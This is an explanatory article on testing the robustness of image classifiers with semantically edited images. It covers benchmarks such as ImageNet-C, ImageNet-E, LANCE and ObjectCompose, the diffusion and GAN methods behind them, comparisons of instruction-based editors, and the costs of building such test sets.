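# Testing the Robustness of Vision Models with AI-Edited and AI-Generated Images

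## Semantic changes, pixel corruptions and the generators that make edited images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "teapot". Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. Those pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with a validation set of 50,000 images. A classifier that scores well on ImageNet can still mislabel pictures from other conditions. To test robustness, researchers look for such failures by changing pictures without changing the correct label. They have recently begun to make the changed pictures with image generators, neural networks that produce or edit photographic images on request.

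*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of change to an image, which can be illustrated with a photograph of a bird perched in a tree. A program can add random speckle, like the grain of a picture taken in poor light. Someone with access to the classifier can compute a pattern too faint for a person to notice that makes the classifier answer wrongly. An image editor can replace the leaves behind the bird with open water, which is the paper's own example. Most birds in the training photographs sit among trees or grass, so a model may have learned the foliage along with the bird.

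The speckle is a *pixel corruption*, a fixed image-processing operation, such as noise, blur or compression, that a program applies regardless of what the picture shows. The computed pattern turns the photograph into an *adversarial example*, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes as a clean image with a small distortion "carefully crafted to confuse a classifier". The water is a *semantic perturbation*, a visible change to what an image depicts that should leave the correct answer unchanged. The property that changes, here the background, is a *nuisance attribute*, which varies from scene to scene but does not define the label.

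Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-C, the standard test of pixel corruptions. It applies 15 noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths each, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. Snow, frost and fog count as pixel corruptions here because the program overlays them on the whole image regardless of what it shows. Given a photo of a bird on a branch and the instruction "in snow", a generator can put snow on the branch and the bird's back, so that the picture shows a different scene.

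### The test in symbols

The logic is that of a controlled comparison. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a hiring study in which faculty members judged identical résumés under the name John or Jennifer and tended to favour John. Only the name differed, so the name explains the preference. For pictures, write $y$ for the correct label of an image $x$, $a$ for the nuisance attribute under test and $u$ for everything else in the scene and the camera. If $g$ is the process that turns all this into an image, then $x = g(y, a, u)$. An intervention on the attribute replaces $a$ with a new value $a'$ and leaves the rest alone:

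$$x' = g(y, a', u)$$

A model $f$ passes on this image if $f(x') = y$. Over a set $D$ of $n$ images, accuracy is the fraction of passes,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *accuracy drop* is accuracy on the comparison images minus accuracy on the changed images, in percentage points. A model that labels 82 per cent of the comparison images correctly and 76 per cent of the changed ones has a drop of 6 points.

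*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) breaks $g$ into a causal chain. The task separates the concept of interest from its environment, which contains distracting objects and appearance factors such as weather and lighting. A sensor captures the scene, and a rendering step may then compress or stylise the result. A change of background or weather intervenes on the environment, while sensor noise and JPEG compression enter later in the chain. An adversarial attack alters the finished image directly. Artistic style is classed as rendering, alongside compression, which is awkward because an embroidered bird differs from a photographed one in much more than image quality.

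Ordinary photographs already vary in pose, background and other factors, but these factors do not vary independently of the class. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared every ImageNet validation image with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors set it apart. They marked pose and background for around 80 per cent of the images. The dog photographs differ more than others in pose and background, and less in colour and pattern. If a model does badly on photographs with unusual poses, part of the reason may be which animals they show. Changing the pose of the same dog removes that explanation, provided that nothing else changes.

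A test also needs a rule for combining many changes into one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions $c$, and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is a worst case over all distortions $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Tests with semantic perturbations mostly follow the first pattern. The average should weight each change by how often it occurs in the world, but few test builders know those frequencies. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of snow on a road sign, which is rare within the ordinary range of conditions but which a robustness test deliberately makes common. An accuracy drop under snow therefore describes how the model behaves in snow. Forecasting the error rate on the road would also require knowing how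 often it snows there.

### Which attributes researchers vary

The lists differ from one benchmark to the next, but most changes fall under seven headings:

- Background: a cow stands on a beach instead of on grassland.
- Size and position: a dog shrinks until it covers 5 per cent of the image, or moves to a corner.
- Pose: a chair lies on its side and the camera looks down on it.
- Texture and material: a teapot has the stripes of a zebra.
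- Weather and lighting: snow covers a street sign, or dusk falls on it.
- Style: a painting or a piece of embroidery takes the place of a photograph.
- Accompanying objects: a person stands in front of a bicycle and hides part of it.

Whether any of these is a nuisance depends on the task. Snow on a road sign doesn't change the sign's meaning, but a program that reports road conditions has to detect the snow. Texture is the hardest case because it helps define some classes. A leopard without spots, for example, may no longer count as a leopard. Small changes in context can also affect a classifier. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) filled a computer model of a coffee mug with varying mixtures of coffee, water and milk. The classifier's answer stayed the same across all liquids for only 20.7 per cent of the viewpoints, though a person would have said "mug" every time.

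### How the generators work

Nobody has the true function $g$, so a generator approximates it by learning from many photographs. Two generator designs matter for robustness tests.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the older one, the generative adversarial network or GAN. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a training photograph and not a product of $G$. Training alternates between the two: $D$ improves at telling the sources apart, then $G$ improves at making $D$ err. In symbols,

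$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to the police. With unlimited capacity and training, generated images would have the same distribution as real ones, and the best $D could do would be to output a probability of one half for every image. Real networks don't reach this point, and $G$ can collapse, mapping many codes to the same image and losing the variety of the data.

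After training, the tester keeps only $G$. It is useful because nearby codes in the latent space, the space of all possible codes, tend to give similar images. Goodfellow and colleagues moved along straight lines between codes and got handwritten digits that changed gradually from a 1 to a 5 to a 7. Similarly, if someone can find a suitable direction in the latent space, moving along it can gradually change one visible property of a generated photograph.

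Diffusion models, the second design, start from the opposite end: they learn to repair damaged images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add random noise to a training photograph $x_0$ in $T$ small steps, where step $t$ adds noise of variance $\beta_t$. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because the noisy image at any step has a closed form:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

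Here $\epsilon$ is pure Gaussian noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the photograph still has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, against 0.96 for the noise, and by step 1,000 its weight is under 0.01. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and the step number and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Once the network can predict the noise, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the clean image:

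$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To make a new picture, the sampler starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes a fraction of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is rough at first and sharpens along the way. An editing program can use it to measure a property of the picture before it is finished and steer the remaining steps. Li and colleagues make backgrounds plainer or busier this way.

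Running all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into the latent space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a smaller array and the other rebuilds it. Latent space here holds compressed images, whereas in a GAN it holds the random codes from which images are generated. The paper also added cross-attention layers, which feed the words of a prompt into the denoising network, so that a user can ask for "a bird over open water".

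A prompt on its own often has too weak an effect, and most systems strengthen it by guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains a single network both with the condition and with an empty token in its place. When generating, the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one to the other. With $\tau$ for the prompt and $\varnothing$ for the empty token, the formula in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) becomes

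$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \tau) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that raising $s$ makes images match the prompt better but differ less from one another. In a robustness test, a high $s$ produces unmistakable snow, but perhaps only in the same few kinds of scene, in which case the test covers a narrower range of winter conditions than its size suggests.

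Editing a particular photograph, rather than generating a new image, often requires *inversion*, which means finding the noise or latent code from which the generator reproduces that photograph. For a GAN, this means searching for a $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is as close as possible to the original. For a diffusion model, it usually means running a deterministic version of the sampler in reverse, because the ordinary sampler adds fresh noise and would produce a different picture each time. The reproduction is rarely perfect, and its errors enter the test image along with the requested change. Textual inversion, despite its name, is a different procedure that finds a new "word" for a whole class of images rather than recovering a single image.

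### Earlier ways of changing a picture, and 3D rendering

Researchers varied backgrounds, textures and poses in test images well before generators could. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) rates sources of test images by realism, how well they scale to many classes and changes, and whether the strength of a change can vary continuously. It rates photographs that people collect as realistic but neither scalable nor continuous, and pixel corruptions as scalable and continuous but not realistic.

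The simplest way to make a semantic change is to cut out an object and paste it onto a different background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this to build ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. Pasting leaves visible seams, so they made two sets that both have them. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two sets therefore isolates the effect of the background's class, which is 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues object that the artifacts are obvious enough to cast doubt on the measurement. The Mixed-Same control answers much of this objection, though perhaps not all, since a fish pasted into a forest may clash with its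 surroundings in light and scale more than a fish pasted into another fish's water. Another limitation is that ImageNet-9 only swaps backgrounds, so it cannot make one slightly harder. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses cut-outs as control images, placing segmented objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to find out how much a model can recognise from the object alone.

Style transfer repaints a picture in the style of another while roughly keeping its outlines. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to make Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. They also combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. When people picked one of the two objects, they nearly always went by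 shape, while the networks more often went by texture. These combined images show which cue a model follows, but many were hard for people to recognise too. On Stylized-ImageNet, a standard network had the right label among its top five guesses for 16.4 per cent of images, compared with 92.9 per cent on ordinary ImageNet. Because the whole picture is repainted, this drop can't be separated into the effects of the object's material, the background and the general strangeness of the picture.

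ObjectNet contains no synthetic images. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. Of 95,824 photographs, 50,000 in 313 classes passed inspection; in 23 per cent of the submissions the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object. At 1.5 minutes a picture and 10 dollars an hour, wages alone come to roughly 24,000 dollars. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, but there is no matching photograph of the same object upright in its usual place, and Li and colleagues argue that one cannot separate the effect of the attributes from that of a new kind of photograph. Barbu and colleagues had already reported that further training on ObjectNet images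 helps only a little, which they take as a sign that the rotations, rooms and viewpoints cause the difficulty. This is suggestive, but it does not show how much each contributes in a given picture. The method also excludes anything a worker cannot pick up and turn around, so there are no animals, cars or weather, and *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset has biases of its own.

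A 3D renderer comes closest to the ideal intervention because it computes $g$ explicitly. In Leclerc and colleagues' 3DB framework, the user supplies 3D models of an object and a surrounding scene, and sets rotation, distance, background, surface texture and lighting separately. The user can change one setting without affecting the others, or change two together to see how they interact. For example, the classifier easily recognised an orange at double zoom on most backgrounds but had difficulty in one brightly lit mountain landscape. To test whether such failures also occurred in real photographs, Leclerc and colleagues recreated five failures and five successes for each object in a studio with physical objects. In 85 per cent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both, though agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer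 and the drill.

The drawback of rendering is that it needs a 3D model of each object. Leclerc and colleagues collected 3D models for only 16 ImageNet classes, and these did not always look like the objects in photographs. The classifier recognised the rendered bowl, on a white background and in an easy pose, 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. Dünkel and colleagues add that conventional rendering handles some changes badly, especially snow. Diffusion models handle both problems well because they need no 3D model for a new class and their training data included many images of snow.

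Rendering still controls pose better than generative editing does. A prompt such as "seen from behind" doesn't specify an exact angle, and a generator that works on flat images may change an animal's shape or markings when turning it. The "direction" setting in ImageNet-E does take an exact angle, but it only rotates the object's pixels within the picture plane, so it can tip a dog onto its side but cannot show the dog's far side. A renderer can turn the same dog through a full circle, ten degrees at a time, while keeping the fur, light and lawn unchanged.

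## Editing an existing photograph

A tester without a 3D model of the dog can start from a photograph of it and change one part of the scene. In the notation $x = g(y, a, u)$, the photograph already contains everything in $u$, from the light to the lens, even though nobody can list it all. An edit therefore gives a matched pair of images, the source and the edited version, that ideally differ in one attribute. If a model labels the source correctly and the edited version wrongly, the change explains the error.

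Pairing each edited image with its source also makes small drops in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 source images and 760 of 1,000 edited ones, a drop of 4 points. If the two sets showed unrelated scenes, the standard error of that drop would be about 1.9 points. If the images are paired, and 60 go from right to wrong while 20 go from wrong to right, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, because images that are hard for reasons unrelated to the edit affect both accuracies equally.

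All this assumes that the editor leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Some methods enforce this with an outline of the object, and others with a record of how the generator produced the original. The newest editors rely only on their training to do this.

### Editing with a mask: ImageNet-E

A mask is a map of the same size as the image, with 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-S, which supplies masks for part of ImageNet, and used a diffusion model to redraw what lies outside them. To make the background of a photograph $x$ busier or plainer, their Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

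1. Add noise to the photograph up to step $t_0 = 50$, which blurs out the details of the background but leaves its rough layout.
2. At each step $t$ from $t_0$ down to 1, estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the noisy image $x_t$.
3. Measure the complexity $\mathcal{L}_c$ of that estimate and compute its gradient, the direction in which the image would become more complex.
4. Take a denoising step for the background, shifted along the gradient:

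$$x^{b}_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t) + \lambda\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\mathcal{L}_c(\hat{x}_0),\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

5. Add noise to the original photograph again, this time to the level of step $t$, and call the result $x^o$.
6. Take the object from $x^o$ and everything else from the new background:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1 - M) \odot x^{b}_{t-1}$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the mean and variance of an ordinary denoising step, $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. A positive value makes the background busier and a negative value makes it plainer.

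Step 6 copies the object from the original every time, so the finished picture shows the same animal, apart from the faint noise of the last step. After each blend, the network denoises the whole picture, so it can hide the join by drawing grass right up to the animal's paws. Li and colleagues compared simple pasting with repeated blending on size changes, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart the statistics of two sets of images are and is lower when the sets are more alike. Simple pasting scored 50.64 and repeated blending scored 32.59.

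Complexity here is the summed strength of the waves into which a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ decomposes an image:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum |\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))|$$

$\mathcal{A}$ extracts the amplitude of each wave. Dense foliage needs more strong waves than a plain wall does. The sum covers all frequencies because Li and colleagues got noisy backgrounds instead of richly textured ones when they raised only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They checked the results with a standard texture statistic based on how often different grey levels appear side by side. That statistic rose along with $\mathcal{L}_c$, but it has no gradient, so it cannot guide the generator.

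The same procedure can produce a deliberately difficult background. Li and colleagues replaced $\mathcal{L}_c$ with a classifier's error on the correct label, so that each step changes the background to make that classifier more likely to fail. The scene changes visibly, but the change depends on the chosen classifier, as it does in an adversarial example.

Moving or resizing the object takes one more operation, because the animal leaves a hole behind. Algorithm 2 first removes it by inpainting, which fills a masked area with content that fits the surroundings. A matrix then gives every pixel of the object its new place. Let the box around the object have its corner at $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$. Multiplied out, the matrices for size, position and direction move the pixel at $(x_i, y_i)$ as follows:

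- Size: to $(s x_i + \Delta x,\; s y_i + \Delta y)$
- Position: to $(x_i + w',\; y_i + h')$
- Direction: to $(x_i\cos\theta + y_i\sin\theta,\; y_i\cos\theta - x_i\sin\theta)$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. The terms $\Delta x = (1-s)(x + w/2)$ and $\Delta y = (1-s)(y + h/2)$ keep the object's centre in place when the object is scaled by $s$. Finally, the program adds noise to the empty background up to step 25 and denoises it without guidance, blending in the transformed object at every step as before. Fewer steps are enough because the background should not change.

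Two details matter when programming the matrices from the paper. Li and colleagues let $w'$ range from 0 to $W - w$ and $h'$ from 0 to $H - h$, where $W$ and $H$ are the dimensions of the image. These ranges give the possible positions of the box's corner, but if the values are used as shifts, they can push an animal out of the frame unless its box starts at the image's own corner. The rotation matrix turns the object about the origin, so the program has to move the object's centre to the origin first and move it back afterwards.

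ImageNet-E applies these tools to 4,352 source images from 373 classes. Nearly all of them show animals, which Li and colleagues chose because animals tend to appear in nature without cluttered backgrounds. Each photograph has 11 variants, for a total of 47,872 images:

- Five variants change the background: $\lambda = -20$, $\lambda = 20$, the classifier-guided version, a background from a random photograph, and $\lambda = 0$, which requests no change and serves as a control.
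- Four variants change the size. In one, the animal is as large as the frame allows, and in the others it covers 10, 8 or 5 per cent of the image.
- One variant moves the animal to a random position.
- One variant rotates it by a random angle.

The position variant starts from the images in which the animal covers 5 per cent of the image, since a large animal has no room to move. The results should therefore be compared with those for the small animal in its original position. Comparing them with results for the source photograph would mix the effect of moving the animal with the effect of shrinking it.

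Li and colleagues also ran the background and size edits on the whole ImageNet-S validation set (10,919 images in 919 classes), so the method isn't limited to animals. It does need a mask for every photograph, and they found that their diffusion model drew people badly. Because the mask preserves the object's original pixels, the edit can't change the light on the object or add anything to its surface. A dog photographed at noon still looks sunlit in front of a dark forest, and a dog placed in a snowy scene has no snow on its back.

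### Editing the caption: LANCE

A frequency measure can be used to make a background busier, but a tester may want to describe a specific change in words, such as putting a dog sled in mist or replacing the huskies that pull it with schnauzers. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) changes one element of the photograph's caption, then has a generator redraw the photograph to match. The method needs no mask or predefined list of attributes.

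First, an image-captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in at least 20 words, since a short caption offers little to change. A language model then rewrites one element of the caption. Prabhu and colleagues trained this model by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 600 example edits from the larger GPT-3.5 turbo. The edits are of five types: the subject of the sentence, its object, an adjective, the background (including the weather), and the domain, as when a photo becomes a painting. A filter discards edits whose meaning is too close to the correct label, so that "dog" doesn't turn into "cat" when the label is "dog", and edits that are nearly synonymous with the original words. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 rewritten captions by hand and found the requested type of edit in 89 per cent. The rate was lowest for adjectives, at 82 per cent, mostly because the model had changed some other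 word.

Next, the generator has to reproduce the original photograph before it can alter it. Running the deterministic sampler in reverse turns the photograph's latent code $z_0$ into noise $z_K$ over $K = 50$ steps. In principle, running the sampler forward from $z_K$ with the same caption should return the photograph. In practice guidance gets in the way. At the scale $s = 7.5$ that Prabhu and colleagues use, the guidance formula becomes

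$$\hat\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_k, c) - 6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_k, \varnothing),$$

where $c$ is the caption and $\varnothing$ the empty token. The large coefficients magnify small errors, and the picture drifts away from the original.

*Null-text inversion* corrects the drift by adjusting the empty token. The program first records the path $z_0, \dots, z_K$ with a small guidance scale, at which errors stay small. It then goes back from noise to image at full guidance. At each step it tunes a separate version of the empty token, $\varnothing_k$, until the sampler lands close to the recorded path:

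$$\min_{\varnothing_k} \big\| z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{z}_k$ is the point the sampler has reached and $S_{k-1}$ is one step of the deterministic sampler. The network's weights and the caption remain fixed. The advantage of tuning the empty token rather than the caption is that the caption stays an ordinary sentence in which a user can change a word.

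Changing a word and running the sampler again would still produce different dogs in a different landscape. *Prompt-to-prompt* editing prevents this by reusing attention maps. A generator's cross-attention layers assign each word of the prompt a weight at every location in the image, and the weights for "husky" form a map of where the huskies are. The program records these maps while it reconstructs the photograph, then inserts them for some of the steps when it generates the picture for the new caption, so the schnauzers appear where the huskies were. LANCE inserts them for 80 per cent of the steps. It also inserts the self-attention maps, which relate locations in the image to one another and preserve shapes and layout, for a fraction $f$ of the steps.

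A high value of $f$ keeps the scene almost unchanged, which suits a small edit such as a new colour. A new background or a change of weather needs a low value, because a high one would preserve too much of the old layout. No single setting works for all edits, so the program tries six values from 0.4 to 0.9 and tests the results automatically.

The test uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors in the same space. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be its image and text encoders, $x$ and $x'$ the images before and after the edit, and $c$ and $c'$ their captions. The directional similarity is the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption:

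$$\frac{\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big)}{\|E_I(x') - E_I(x)\|\;\|E_T(c') - E_T(c)\|}$$

An image passes if this value exceeds 0.2. (Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as one minus the cosine, but their algorithm keeps images that score above the threshold, which only makes sense for the cosine itself.) The threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, but it can't be much stricter because image and text vectors rarely align even for a good edit. So an image can pass even if much of what changed has nothing to do with the caption. Two further checks make this less likely. The edited image must remain similar to the original in CLIP's space, with a threshold of 0.7, and it must match the new caption better than the old one.

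Prabhu and colleagues applied the method to 750 photographs from 15 classes that models tend to recognise by their surroundings, and obtained 781 edited images. As a control, they reconstructed the photographs without changing the caption. The edits are spread unevenly across classes, with many for "swimming cap" and few for "hockey puck", which weakens the matching between edited and source images. The accuracy drop compares the average over all edited images with the average over all source images, so a class with many surviving edits weighs more in the first average than in the second. If swimming caps are harder to recognise than hockey pucks, part of the drop comes from the mix of classes. Counting each source image once for every edit made from it would remove the problem.

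Some edits go wrong in ways that no CLIP threshold catches. For photographs labelled "space bar", the language model replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which removed the space bar too. When the edit turned a woman in a miniskirt into a "middle-aged woman", the generator also changed her clothes, presumably because its training images link clothing with age. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits on whether the image showed the requested change, using a scale from 1 to 5. Adjective edits scored highest, at 4.1, and background edits scored lowest, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. Caption-based editing is therefore weakest at changing backgrounds, which is the change masks handle best.

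### Combining masks with text: ObjectCompose

*ObjectCompose* (2024) combines the two approaches. It argues that frequency-based guidance, as in ImageNet-E, controls only general properties of the background, and that caption-based editing distorts the object because nothing keeps it fixed while the scene changes. ObjectCompose therefore separates the object from the background automatically and redraws the background with a text-to-image generator.

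The method makes two kinds of change. For a natural change, a new prompt describes a different background, such as another place, colour or texture. For an optimised change, a search adjusts the generator's latent code and the numerical form of the prompt until a chosen classifier misclassifies the picture. Accuracy on natural changes indicates how well a model handles other plausible backgrounds. Accuracy on optimised changes is closer to a worst case, and is usually lower for the classifier that guided the search than for others. Because the two accuracies measure different things, averaging them obscures both results.

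### Instruction-based editors

Testers can also give an editing model a photograph and a command, such as "make the wall behind the dog red". This has been possible since at least 2023 and much more reliable since 2025. It is simpler because it requires no mask, caption or inversion. However, testers can't directly control what stays the same, so they need to know how well each editing model preserves the rest of the image.

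Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, measured this for 16 editors on 572 photographs. A vision-language model listed the objects in each photograph and wrote three successive instructions of different types, 1,716 in all. An object detector checked whether edits to the presence, position or number of objects had succeeded, and a vision-language model judged edits to colours, materials, text and backgrounds. These verdicts agreed with human raters 81.3 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 85.5 per cent.

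Consistency compares the parts that should not have changed. A network called DINOv3 turns each region into a vector, and the score averages the similarity of the background, $s_{\text{bg}}$, with the mean similarity of the unedited objects:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(s_{\text{bg}} + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{o \in P} s_o\Big)$$

$P$ is the set of objects that no instruction so far was meant to change. If the instruction replaces the background, only the objects count towards the score. The vectors represent what a region shows rather than its exact pixels, so a score of 94 doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the pixels are unchanged.

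A robustness test normally makes a single edit, so the results for the first instruction matter most. The table shows these results for nine of the editors, along with the change in a score that predicts how attractive people find a picture.

| Editor | Edits carried out (%) | Consistency (out of 100) | Change in attractiveness score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 75.9 | 92.5 | 0.76 | 14.6 |
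| FLUX.2-max (Black Forest Labs) | 75.6 | 92.9 | 0.65 | 36.9 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 75.2 | 94.5 | 0.22 | 35.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 73.9 | 93.5 | 2.21 | 23.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 81.0 | 2.27 | 26.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba, open) | 72.9 | 84.2 | 1.47 | 115.1 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 70.7 | 93.9 | 0.56 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev (Black Forest Labs, open) | 60.0 | 95.3 | 0.73 | 29.2 |
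| InstructPix2Pix (2023, open) | 37.4 | 76.9 | 1.18 | 4.1 |

For testing a classifier, consistency matters more than following instructions. A tester can find and discard images where the requested edit didn't happen, but an image with an unrequested change to the object looks like a successful test image. GPT-Image-1 followed most instructions but was a poor choice by this standard. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev's high consistency score should be treated with some caution, because an editor that returns the photograph unchanged is also perfectly consistent.

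Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-Image-1 tends to beautify photographs, and Nano Banana 2 appears to do so too, judging by the attractiveness score. Cleaner light and sharper outlines may make a picture easier to classify, and the beautification would then hide part of the accuracy drop that the requested change causes.

Results get worse when a picture is edited repeatedly. After three successive instructions, the best editor had carried out all three only 41.6 per cent of the time, and the consistency of GPT-Image-1.5 had fallen from 94.5 to 88.5. Qwen-Image-Edit carried out all three only 22.6 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on real photographs and edits its own output poorly. A tester who wants light, moderate and heavy snow should therefore make each version from the source photograph instead of adding snow to the previous version.

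Success also depends on the kind of edit. Chen and colleagues report that Nano Banana changes colour and material well but often fails to move objects or change their number, and that other editors behave similarly. They left out style changes because they found no reliable way to define a correct one.

Newer editors now perform best. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 58 editing methods in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved the most English-language tasks (56.6 per cent), followed by Google's Nano Banana Pro (54.6 per cent). Sunburst also best preserved what the instruction did not mention. The strongest open model, HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct, solved 23.0 per cent.

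That gap probably overstates the difference for robustness tests. The tasks require an editor to work out what the result should look like, such as how a scene changes over time or how a puzzle continues, whereas a tester can simply describe the change. Yang and colleagues put the open editor FLUX.2 Klein 9B into a system in which one language model planned each edit and another checked it, with drawing tools for precise marks. Its score rose from 12.9 to 48.0 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to draw. On the explicit instructions in the table, Qwen-Image-Edit is only 3 points behind the leader in carrying out edits but 10 points behind GPT-Image-1.5 in consistency, which is the gap that affects a matched pair.

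A tester who downloads an open editor can still produce new images with the same model years later. A company can change or withdraw a hosted editor at any time, and OpenAI's went from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5 in little more than a year. When a test uses a hosted editor, it is therefore safer to publish the edited images.

### What a set of edits costs

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, give unusually complete figures for a recent editor, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0. They attempted 5,079 edits and obtained 4,396, or 86.6 per cent. This took 16.94 hours with two processes running in parallel and cost about 643 yuan, roughly 90 US dollars. A vision-language model then checked every pair and accepted 2,959 as usable, or 58 per cent of the attempts. Editing cost about 3 US cents per usable pair, not counting the models that wrote the instructions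 and checked the results. By comparison, the wages for ObjectNet came to nearly 50 cents per photograph that passed inspection.

Sun and colleagues edited images to change the correct answer to a question about them, so their edits are not semantic perturbations. The same procedure can produce semantic perturbations if the checking model accepts a pair only when the correct label stays the same. The share of pairs it accepts may differ, because each of Sun and colleagues' edits changed a single object or property, while adding a new background or snowfall changes much more of the picture and gives the editor more chances to make mistakes.

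Their rules for writing instructions are useful for any test of this kind. Each instruction names what is in the picture now and where it is, describes the replacement, fixes its pose, size, position, material and style, and lists what must stay the same, including the framing and the lighting. A tester should also check the output format, because Qwen-Image-3.0 returned images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels whatever the shape of the original. The source image needs the same resizing before the comparison, or the pair will differ in proportions or cropping as well as in content.

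### Choosing a method for each attribute

The choice of editing method depends mainly on whether the object's own pixels should change. Only a mask guarantees that they stay the same, for example when the background is replaced. When the edit has to change the object too, as with snow or evening light, a mask blocks that change, so a caption or an instruction works better.

| Attribute | Suitable method | Typical failure |
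|---|---|---|
| Background | Mask, with a prompt or complexity guidance | The object keeps its old light, or an inexact mask leaves a rim of the old background |
| Size, position, tilt | Mask, inpainting and a matrix | Traces remain where the object stood |
| Colour and material | Instruction | The object's shape changes too, or the new material suits another class |
| Weather and lighting | Instruction or caption | The editor rearranges or beautifies the scene |
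| Style | Caption or instruction | Details that identify the class disappear |
| Accompanying objects | Caption or instruction | The new object hides or replaces the labelled one, or appears in the wrong number |
| Pose and viewpoint | 3D rendering, where a model exists | A photo editor has to invent the side that the camera didn't see |

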